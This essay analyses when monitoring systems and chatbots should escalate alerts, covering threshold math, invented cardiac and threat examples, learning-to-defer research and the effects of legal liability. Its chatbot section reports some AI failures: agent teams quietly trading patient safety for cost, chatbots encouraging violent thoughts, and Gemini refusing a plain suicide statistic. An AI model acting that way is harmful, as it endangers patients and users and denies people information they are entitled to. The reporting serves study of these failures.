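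The response to an alert matters as much as the monitor's error rate. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her about her tan made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight.

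Tennessee requires schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence against a school. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended, which is to catch problems before they become police matters. Reading the rest of the chat, or asking the girl what she meant, would have taken a few minutes.

### When a step is worth taking

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *F* be the cost of acting needlessly, and *M* the harm that acting would avert if the danger is real, minus any harm that acting does. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it is needless with probability 1 − *p*. Not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. It is therefore better to act when

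*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Doctors call this the threshold model, which *The threshold model revisited* credits to Pauker and Kassirer. *How do physicians decide to treat* illustrates it with a sore throat. A doctor who can't be sure that strep is the cause may still prescribe antibiotics if strep is likely enough that the benefits of treatment outweigh the harms.

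Suppose *M* is 200 and, on the same scale, a needless phone call counts as 1, a needless ambulance as 20, and a needless visit from armed police as 100. The call is then worth making above a risk of about 0.5% (1/201), the ambulance is worth sending above about 9% (20/220), and the police above about 33% (100/300). The same finding can therefore justify one step and rule out another, so a system that can only stay silent or sound a full alarm will often do the wrong thing.

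### A jagged signal at breakfast

The numbers in this example are invented. An 80-year-old man who lives alone wears a heart patch. At 7:40 a.m. it transmits 15 seconds of a fast, jagged signal. This could be ventricular tachycardia, but brushing his teeth could also shake the electrodes and produce a very similar trace. The software checks the next half-minute of the recording, which is too noisy to help, and puts the risk at 3%.

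A 3% risk justifies a phone call but not an ambulance. The call also changes the estimate. Suppose that 90% of people who are fine pick up and say so, and that only 10% of people in danger do. If he picks up and says he is fine, the risk falls to about 0.3%, which is too low to justify another call. If he doesn't answer, the risk rises to about 22%, which is high enough to send the ambulance.

| What the monitoring centre does | Expected cost at 3% risk |
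|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 |
| Sends an ambulance at once | 19.4 |
| Calls, then sends an ambulance unless he answers and sounds well | 3.5 |

The last figure accounts for the call itself, needless ambulances for people who were in the shower, and missing the few who say they are fine when they aren't. It leaves out the harm from a late ambulance, but even if the delay removed two-fifths of the ambulance's benefit, calling first would still be better than doing nothing.

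Above the 9% threshold, sending an ambulance is better than doing nothing, but it may still be worse than calling first. With these numbers and no harm from delay, calling first is better until the risk reaches about 45%. If the delay removed a fifth of the benefit, that point would fall to about 23%. For a clear recording of a rhythm that can kill within minutes, the centre should send the ambulance first and call while it is on its way.

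### Who chooses the costs

The result depends heavily on *M*. With the numbers above, ten needless ambulances count as much as one averted harm, which few people would accept if the harm were a certain death. If *M* were 20,000, the ambulance threshold would be 0.1%, and the man with the toothbrush would get an ambulance at once. *M* also depends on whether help would work, so it can be small even when the danger is terrible, if the ambulance would almost certainly arrive too late.

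The rule also needs an accurate estimate of the risk. If the software reports 3% when the true risk is 1% or 10%, comparing its estimate with the threshold can lead to the wrong decision. The simplest version of the rule also assumes that the probability of danger and the value of acting are independent, an assumption that *The threshold model revisited* examines. They may be related. For example, a very frail patient may be both more likely to have a dangerous rhythm and less likely to survive treatment. *F* can change too, because each false alarm may make people slower to answer the next one.

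*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* notes that the user of such a method must supply the costs, which can be medical, monetary, psychological or social. A heart patient can reasonably set many of these with a doctor, since the patient bears the danger and most of the nuisance. The ambulance service should also have a say, because a needless trip may keep a crew from someone else.

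With threats of violence, a false report harms an innocent user, while a failure to report can harm a stranger. The company that sets the threshold may suffer little from either, so it shouldn't set the threshold alone. A legislature or regulator could at least decide how many false reports are acceptable for each real one. In Lawrence, a school board member defended the monitoring at a public meeting by saying, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good." A parent can argue with her or vote against her, but has no such way to challenge a threshold set inside a company's software.

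### From a first look to a backup

The rule suggests an order of steps for a finding that is unclear and not immediately deadly:

1. Gather more data without disturbing anyone.
2. Ask the monitored person.
3. Tell one named recipient.
4. Set a deadline for that person to reply.
5. If the deadline passes, tell a named backup.
6. Record what happened, including whether the danger was real.

The early steps take little effort and often resolve the finding, but the AI should skip them in some cases. For example, a patient who has collapsed can't answer a question, and a question may warn a person who is planning an attack.

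A monitor that can take another reading should usually do so before it alerts anyone, because one more piece of data can change its estimate a lot. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that works through emergency cases from hospital records and gives a probability for every option at each step. In one patient with abdominal pain, it put the probability of a blood clot in the lungs at 0.45 after a scan of the abdomen and at 0.96 after a scan of the chest. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and many findings won't have a test that settles them so clearly.

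The evidence for naming a recipient comes mostly from medical test results, which pose much the same problem. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* describes a software error that kept some alerts about blood in patients' stool, a possible sign of cancer, from reaching the patients' own doctors. After staff corrected the error, the share of these alerts without timely follow-up fell from 29.9% to 5.4%. The samples were small (117 alerts before the correction and 55 after), but the improvement was immediate and lasted through the following months.

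A named recipient may be away. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of American veterans' hospitals, describes biopsy results that went only to a clinician on maternity leave. Another clinician, covering for a colleague, got more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result. A backup therefore needs enough time to do the job. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms*, a review, describes a better arrangement, in which a radiology department tracked abnormal mammograms itself. The department wrote to the women, arranged their tests, and contacted the referring clinician if it couldn't reach someone. Only 1% of the women went without follow-up.

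The deadline covers cases where nobody receives the alert, such as a voicemail that is never played. *The rules of actionable reporting*, a guide for radiologists, advises speaking to the other doctor about urgent findings, if only to confirm that they have seen the report. This isn't yet routine. In a 2026 poll of 96 delegates at a European radiology congress, 45% had no formal policy for alerting the doctors who had requested the scans.

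Without the last step, nobody can know whether the thresholds are right. The record should include the probability at each stage as well as the final decision. Bao and colleagues' system logs each question, the information it had at the time and the rule it applied. This allowed them to trace each of the four cases where it was confident and wrong to a single imaging report. Hospitals can't learn from errors in this way if the log contains only "alert dismissed".

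### What to put in the alert

An alert about the man with the heart patch might read:

> To the nurse on call: The patient may have had ventricular tachycardia for 15 seconds at 7:40, but movement could also explain the signal. The recording is attached. Of the last 100 cases like this one, 22 were real. The patient did not answer his phone at 7:42. Please send an ambulance or rule out ventricular tachycardia by 7:45. After that, the backup nurse will take over.

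"22 of the last 100" is more useful than "high risk" because the nurse can weigh it against the downside of sending an ambulance needlessly. It also shows that most such alerts are false, without suggesting that this one doesn't matter. The attached recording lets the nurse judge the situation independently. Mentioning the innocent explanation may help too, though the evidence on automation bias gives little reason to think an explanation alone will stop people from following a wrong alert.

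The alert should also separate what the system checked and found normal from what it couldn't check. "No answer at 7:42" is evidence, while "no phone number on file" only means that the system couldn't call. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the recording is enough of the conversation for a reviewer to tell a joke from a plan. The Tennessee girl's mother complained that the software picked out words without looking at their context, and a reviewer who receives only the flagged sentence lacks most of that context too.

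### One agent in charge

A company might divide these steps among several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. One could read the sensor data, another could contact the patient and a third could write to the nurse. Each might then leave the patient's safety to the others, as people in teams sometimes do.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that this happens. They asked AI agents to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but they couldn't meet both requirements with the data they had. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coder agents that used the same model.

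The teams usually wrote software that missed more patients than a single agent's did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and no more than about 5 with the remaining two. Each comparison used the same goals and the same model, so dividing the work had changed the balance between money and lives without anyone deciding to change it.

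The researchers used another AI model to read the transcripts. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the complete software less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for most of the gap across the models.

The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Naming a safety lead without the written requirements helped with three of the models but gave uneven results with the other two. A group chat helped only some models. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety or having coders escalate concerns to the manager.

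The same combination also worked best on a second task, building a news recommender, though it only partly closed the gap for one model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents were writing software, not answering live alerts. Still, the result is a good reason to make one agent responsible for an alert until a named person accepts it, and to let that agent overrule the others.

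### Learning to defer

The steps so far assume that someone sets the thresholds by hand. In *learning to defer*, a model learns from data when to decide a case itself and when to pass it to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

The aim is to make the model and the person as accurate as possible together, so the most useful cases to hand over are those that the person is much more likely than the model to get right. These aren't always the cases the model finds difficult. If a recording is too blurred for either the software or the cardiologist to interpret, it would be better to take another recording than to send it to the cardiologist.

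The right threshold for handing a case to a person also depends on how busy the reviewers are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the reviewers' queue in its model. The system should hand over a case when the expected loss from its own error is greater than the loss from adding one more case to the reviewers' work, including the delay to other cases. Suppose an error is a loss of 100, and a review is a loss of 5 when the reviewers are idle. The system should then hand over any case that it has more than a 5% chance of getting wrong. If a long queue raises the loss from a review to 20, the threshold rises to 20%.

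Raising the threshold for human review when reviewers are busy makes sense for the reviewers but is worrying for flagged users. A user with a 10% chance of being in danger would get a human review on a quiet Tuesday but not on a busy Saturday. For serious dangers, the deployer should set a level of risk above which a person always reviews the case, and hire enough reviewers to do so.

Saketos and colleagues also address a problem with most monitoring systems, which receive the right answer only for cases they send to reviewers. If a system becomes wrongly confident about some type of case, it stops sending those cases, so reviewers can't correct the error. Their algorithm therefore treats the model as unreliable at first and relies on it more as reviewed cases accumulate. A simpler precaution is to send reviewers a small random sample of the cases that the software classifies as safe.

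The tests of the method used mathematics and medical exam questions and assumed that the experts were always right, but people who review alerts make mistakes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) notes that experts' accuracy and availability change with workload and fatigue, and tests an algorithm on experts whose accuracy drifts between perfect and random. Another difficulty in monitoring is that the right answer may take months to arrive or never arrive. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it took more than seven months.

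### How chatbots handle unclear signs of risk

A chatbot can take the second step, asking the person, more easily than any other monitor because it is already talking to them. The evidence suggests that chatbots are good at recognising an obvious crisis but much worse at finding out whether an unclear remark indicates one.

Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about suicide. The chatbots were largely consistent on questions that carried a very high or very low risk, but their answers to questions in between varied. Gemini was also too cautious with low-risk questions and wouldn't directly say how many people in the United States die by suicide each year.

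*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 AI models in conversations with 200 simulated patients, including people at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or drugs, and some at no risk. An AI judge, which the researchers had checked against clinicians' ratings, scored the conversations. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement about risk, but 79.9 for exploring risk, which means asking for the information that would show how serious the danger is. Scores for exploring risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1.

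When two clinicians rated the severity of suicide risk in the same conversation, they gave the same rating only 65.7% of the time. A chatbot that hands over a case should pass on what the user said as well as a severity score, because a clinician might score the case differently.

People often mention their troubles in passing while asking about something else. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested whether this affects how the assistant responds. With three mental health support workers, they wrote nine versions of an everyday conversation in which the user gives five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. No single hint was meant to amount to a crisis. The five hints all came in the last of 21 messages in some runs and were spread through the conversation in others. The table shows how often each model's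 final reply was at least as strong as the support workers thought it should be.

| Model | All five hints in one message | Hints spread over 21 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response in both conditions, so by their standard most of the models treated equal risks unequally. But many of the failed replies were too weak rather than ignoring the user. GPT-5.5 at least suggested getting support in 71% of the conversations with scattered hints. Peart and colleagues ran the models without the extra instructions and safety software that a consumer app may add, so the apps may do better.

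Users may also refuse help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. In each conversation, the user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help at first, but they varied widely in how long they continued. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In all five product lines where the study could compare two versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

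However, a chatbot can keep recommending outside help without checking on the user. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its advice but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies to refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every such reply, although it had almost always stopped recommending outside help. Across all the chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help also asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

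That question matters because people often have a reason for turning to an AI instead of a person. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About 62% had turned to AI because they didn't want to burden or worry someone, and 21% because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent worried that going into hospital would leave their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, without care. A helpline number wouldn't address that worry, but help with arranging his care might.

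Participants also ranked several ways a chatbot could respond to someone who mentions suicide. An immediate handover to a human was ranked first by 21.8% and last by 24.8%. The people with the most signs of risk were the least likely to want crisis resources or a handover. A chatbot may still sometimes need to escalate against a user's wishes, since a suicidal crisis can change what a person wants. But a forced handover can do harm even when the danger is real, because it may teach users to hide their thoughts, and *M* should include that harm.

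Better design can improve how chatbots escalate. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety system from Sword Health, the company that employs most of its authors. A small model reads each message together with the earlier ones. If it detects a possible risk, a second model checks for exaggeration, metaphor or a description of the past. The chatbot receives instructions for handling a crisis only after this second check. Psychologists judged the results in 662 simulated conversations. The estimated chance of a proper response rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B.

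The system caught 92% of risky conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones. About three-quarters of the test conversations were risky, far more than in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the same share of conversations carried a real risk, the system would catch 138 of the 150 risky conversations in every 100,000 and flag about 15,000 harmless ones. The true number of false alarms would probably be lower, because a request for a recipe is easier to recognise as safe than the troubled conversations in the test. Even 15,000 false alarms would be tolerable if each led only to an unnecessary question, but disastrous if each led to a police visit.

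A chatbot shouldn't be the only judge of its own conversations, because it may be contributing to the harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Participants were chosen because of this reported harm, so the study doesn't show how common such replies are. But it suggests that a separate system should watch for danger, because a chatbot that has spent weeks agreeing with a user may not notice that something is wrong.

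### "He won't be laughing after Friday"

In this invented example, a man has complained to a chatbot about his supervisor for a month. One evening he writes, "He won't be laughing after Friday." Earlier he had asked when the office closes and whether the building records who comes in. He may be planning an attack, or he may be planning to resign and collect his things without meeting anyone.

The software should start by reading the three remarks together, since the pattern matters more than any one of them. Suppose it puts the risk at 2%. If a killing counts as a harm of 200 and the police would prevent only half of such attacks, *M* is 100. If a specialist's review counts as a harm of 1, it is worthwhile when the risk is above about 1%. If a needless police visit counts as 20, a report to the police is worthwhile when the risk is above about 17%. At 2%, a specialist should read the conversation,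 but nobody should call the police.

Meanwhile the chatbot can ask him what is happening on Friday. If he says he is handing in his notice, this is reassuring, but less so than the heart patient saying he feels fine, because an attacker, unlike the patient, has a reason to lie. If people with a plan would give this answer 60% as often as people without one, the risk falls only to 1.2%, so the specialist should still look.

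If he instead replies that he has bought a gun and knows where the supervisor parks, the risk rises to about 29%, assuming such a reply is 20 times as common among people who mean it as among people who don't. The specialist should then report him. The company should give the specialist a deadline well before Friday and name a second reviewer to take over if the specialist misses it.

If the specialist decides not to report him, closing the account may be a mistake. It would stop him from using the chatbot, but the company could no longer see whether the risk changed. The company could keep the account under review and have the specialist look again on Thursday. If it does call the police, it should ask them afterwards what they found, because otherwise it won't learn whether 29% was close.

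## How the threat of liability changes behaviour

The records a company uses to check its thresholds can also become evidence in a lawsuit. People who expect blame for failing may do whatever is least likely to get them blamed, although every view about who must act on an alert assumes that this expectation makes them respond better. It therefore matters what jurors and the public blame people for.

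### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient either way. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

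*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with American and German adults and with German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts often leave the decision to a jury. The table gives the average ratings, where a higher number means less blame.

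| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German doctors (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the larger dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the larger dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

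In the first two rows, the dose and the harm are the same and only the AI's advice differs. In 2020 that difference changed the average rating by 1.22 points, a fairly large effect (0.76 standard deviations). Three years later the difference in ratings was 0.42 points among Americans, and among German doctors it was small enough that it could be due to chance. When the AI recommended the larger dose, giving the standard dose instead did not protect the doctor. Americans in 2020 rated that choice slightly worse than following the AI, and the three later groups rated the two choices about equally.

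Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who finished their survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks. The remaining groups ranged from 284 to 401 people, so they may no longer have been fully comparable. The results held, however, when the researchers included everyone who had finished.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested a situation closer to a monitoring alert. Participants in their 2025 experiments read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports how often participants sided with the patient for each description of the AI.

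| What participants read | Brain bleed (652 people) | Cancer (682 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Rejecting a correct flag reduced support for the radiologist's defence by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 13 in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that people often assume AI "gets everything perfect". Telling participants that half the flags were wrong eliminated the drop in support in the brain bleed case, but less than half of it in the cancer case.

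Many monitoring systems raise alerts that are often wrong. If a nurse is sued for dismissing a sepsis alert from a system that is right 12% of the time, the jury ought to hear that figure. If the alert states the figure, the nurse can later show the basis for the decision.

Jurors also seem to care how the person reached the wrong answer. In a 2026 experiment by the same team, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan once, with the AI's flag already visible. That fell to 53% when the radiologist looked once before seeing the flag and again afterwards, even though the radiologist missed the bleed in both cases. A second look takes time,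 but it gives the radiologist evidence of an independent judgment.

### When the driver and the car both fail

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presented participants with invented crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. One drove, and the other was supposed to step in if something went wrong. When only one of them made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

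This difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in each of the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants in the relevant comparisons. It was only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read realistic newspaper articles. All five studies found a difference in the same direction, but the 2.6-point result suggests that the bias may be too small to decide many cases.

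Participants also blamed the machine less when a human was added. They gave it 68 points when it was both the main driver and the backup, but 57 when the backup was a person, although its mistake as main driver was the same in both cases. A carmaker might therefore attract less blame by keeping a human nominally in charge, even one who can't do the job well. Awad and colleagues also worry that drivers might learn not to correct a car's mistakes so that any blame falls on the car. Still, the large award against Tesla in *Benavides* shows that a company can't count on this bias to protect it.

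If people blame the AI itself, a court has to assign that blame to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*) gave 199 Americans cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. At first, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again, this time among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the AI.

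Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. That range is too wide to say how common the shift is, but even a small shift can matter, because under contributory negligence, the strictest American rule, a victim who is 1% at fault gets nothing. When Nguyen and colleagues explained rules like this to participants and showed them the effect on compensation, few changed their answers enough to alter who would be paid.

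### Why acting on every alert can seem safest

These findings give the recipient of an alert a reason to act even when the alert is probably wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The patient then bears the worry and discomfort of extra tests, and everyone helps pay for the tests.

The threshold rule shows how large this effect could be. For the man with the heart patch, a needless ambulance counted as 20 and the harm it could avert as 200, so sending one was worthwhile above a risk of about 9%. But the technician who sends it doesn't bear most of the 20. Suppose a needless trip counts as only 1 for the technician, while a missed emergency counts as 300 because the technician cares about the patient and also fears a lawsuit. The technician's threshold is then 1/301, or about 0.3%.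 The technician would therefore send an ambulance to a patient with a 1% risk, even though this would do more harm than good on average.

The evidence against the recipient may also last. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article, notes that some institutions permanently record an AI's findings on the images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cites a report that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

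Doctors say that fear of lawsuits changes what they do. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* cites an estimate that about three-quarters of doctors worldwide practise some *defensive medicine*, meaning care they choose partly to protect themselves. In *The Mediating Role of Working Hours*, a survey of trainee doctors, those who feared lawsuits more tended to favour ordering unnecessary tests (a correlation of 0.69) and avoiding high-risk patients (0.57). Surveys like this can't show that the fear caused the behaviour, since anxious doctors may be more cautious for other reasons. Avoiding high-risk patients is still worrying, because the people who most need monitoring may struggle to find someone willing to do it.

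The blame experiments can't show how doctors behave either. Each participant read a randomly assigned version of the story, so the experiments are good evidence that an AI's advice can change how people judge the same decision. But participants read a short story alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other. Most malpractice cases also settle without a jury, although lawyers consider what a jury might decide. Bernstein's experiments also left out the radiologist who follows a false flag and harms the patient through needless treatment, so acting on every flag may feel safer than it is.

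A hospital could reduce the pressure without excusing carelessness. It could judge staff by whether they checked the patient, used the information they had and wrote down their reasons, and defend those who did, even if they turned out to be wrong.

### Therapists with a duty to warn

Evidence about a real duty comes from American therapists. After the *Tarasoff* ruling, many states required therapists to warn people whom a patient had threatened, others only permitted it, and a few did neither. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) used these differences to estimate the effect on homicide, and found that mandatory duties seemed to increase the rate by about 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

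An earlier version, Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, describes the method. Edwards compared each state's homicide rate before and after its law took effect, using data from 1981 to 2003. The model controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes and each state's long-term trend, as well as unemployment, police spending and many other factors.

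Edwards suggests several reasons why a duty meant to save lives might also lead to deaths. Patients who know about the duty may hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment. Therapists may turn away dangerous patients, or avoid asking questions whose answers would oblige them to act. In a 1993 survey that Edwards cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. However, therapists had a reason to exaggerate, since the duty exposed them to lawsuits. Edwards did not test which explanation was right.

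Some of the checks support the result. The laws had no consistent effect on car theft, robbery or manslaughter, crimes that a duty to warn shouldn't change much. The estimated effect was larger for killings by someone the victim knew, as one would expect if the duty mattered, because it applies only when the therapist can identify the intended victim.

But states didn't adopt these laws at random. Many adopted them in the late 1980s, when crack cocaine was contributing to killings much more in some cities than in others. Edwards adjusted for cocaine arrests and drug deaths, but good measures of crack use were scarce. The classification of the laws is also debatable. Edwards counted four states as having a mandatory duty because their courts had suggested that they would adopt one in the right case. Economists have since shown that this kind of model can mislead when states adopt a law at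 different times and its effect changes over the years, because the model compares states that adopt the law later with states that already have it.

The estimated 5% rise in homicides also looks large. Edwards cites British research in which people with recent contact with mental health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, a 5% rise in all homicides would mean about 50% more killings by this group. That seems implausible unless the law had kept many of the extra killers out of treatment altogether, which is possible but hard to check.

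Comparing states has a big advantage over asking mock jurors because it measures deaths instead of opinions, but it can't rule out that something else changed in the same states at the same time. The study is a good reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives, but it is weak evidence of how many deaths it causes. It also doesn't show that letting therapists decide whether to warn is safer, because the estimates for states that permitted warnings without requiring them were too imprecise.

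The result may not carry over to chatbots either. A patient who leaves therapy loses treatment that might have prevented violence. A user who hides a plan from a chatbot may lose much less, but might still miss a chance to be persuaded to seek help, and the company would lose its chance to notice the plan.

### Reports that police can't prioritise

US federal law already requires online platforms that become aware of images of child sexual abuse to report them to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The centre tries to locate the users involved and passes the reports to the police.

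Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) studied how well the reporting of online child exploitation works in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They interviewed 66 people from technology companies, the police and civil society, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. Police were overwhelmed by the number of reports, but had even more trouble deciding which to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a person uploading a single image, with nothing to show that one would lead nowhere and the other would uncover a child whom the uploader was still abusing.

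Many reports lacked useful details, such as the user's location. Some concerned illegal images that people had shared widely out of outrage or as a misguided joke. Companies must report these too, and the form has a box for marking them as memes. If a company leaves the box blank and nobody there has looked at the file, police may need a warrant to find out that the report isn't worth pursuing.

This happens partly because software can match an uploaded file to a known image without anyone viewing it. Automatic reports spare employees from seeing terrible images and satisfy the company's legal duty, but they can give the police very little help and leave them much of the work.

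Fear of penalties may add to the volume of reports, but the Stanford researchers mainly blame a lack of engineering time, staff turnover and poor guidance. Their interviewees thought the system was enormously valuable because it leads to the rescue of children and the arrest of abusers. The lesson for chatbots is to specify what a useful report must contain and to pay people to read the reports. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes several improvements made within months of the study, so some of these problems can be fixed.

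Reports of violent threats would probably be harder to sort than reports of illegal images. Software can compare an image with a list of known illegal images, but there is no similar list of sentences that only a future killer would write. If a company faced a fine for each threat it failed to report and no penalty for needless reports, it would have a strong incentive to send every alert to the police.

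### The incentive not to look

The duty to report abuse images begins when a company becomes aware of them, so a company that never looks will have much less to report. Edwards describes the same temptation for therapists, who can remain in "liability-free ignorance" of a patient's state of mind by not asking about it. British Columbia claims that OpenAI took on the job of detecting threats and then did it carelessly. If that claim succeeds, another company might decide it is safest never to take on the job.

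Many platforms resist this temptation and search for abuse images even though the reporting duty doesn't require it, perhaps because they want to protect children or their reputations. But a small company with little money for reviewers may decide not to search, particularly if its competitors promise users complete privacy.

One solution is a duty to monitor, so that a company can't escape liability by staying ignorant. Medicine already has a similar duty in the *Braun Estate* rule on following up test results. The rule intrudes little on patients' privacy, because they agreed to the tests and expect someone to read the results.

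The threat of liability does much more harm when it covers private messages, because a company can't find the few dangerous ones without searching the harmless ones too. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) examines a European proposal to make messaging services assess and reduce the risk that people use them for child sexual abuse. It argues that one article would in effect have forced providers to collect all their users' communications. It also warns that the risk assessments could become an open-ended obligation, since a provider could never be sure it had done enough.

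Chatbot conversations can be even more revealing. Cheon and colleagues point out that these conversations include thoughts and feelings that never lead to any preparation for a crime, and argue that protecting them should be the starting point. Someone who writes about hating a colleague may be trying to calm down. A legal duty to search for such remarks could discourage people from writing them, so the search would find less.

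In the United States, requiring companies to search their services could also make it harder to convict the people they find. The Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before searching private communications, but a company can search its own service voluntarily. After a federal appeals court treated the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as part of the government in 2016, the centre became wary of telling platforms what to look for, because a court might then treat the platforms' searches as government searches and exclude the evidence. If a law ordered chatbot companies to read every conversation, defendants could challenge the evidence on the same grounds.

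A narrower duty could apply only to companies that already scan conversations for violence. They would have to check a random sample of what their software passes as safe, and have enough reviewers to check what it flags. This would involve far less new surveillance than making every company scan, and would stop a company from running a detector and ignoring its results. But companies that don't scan would still have a reason never to start.
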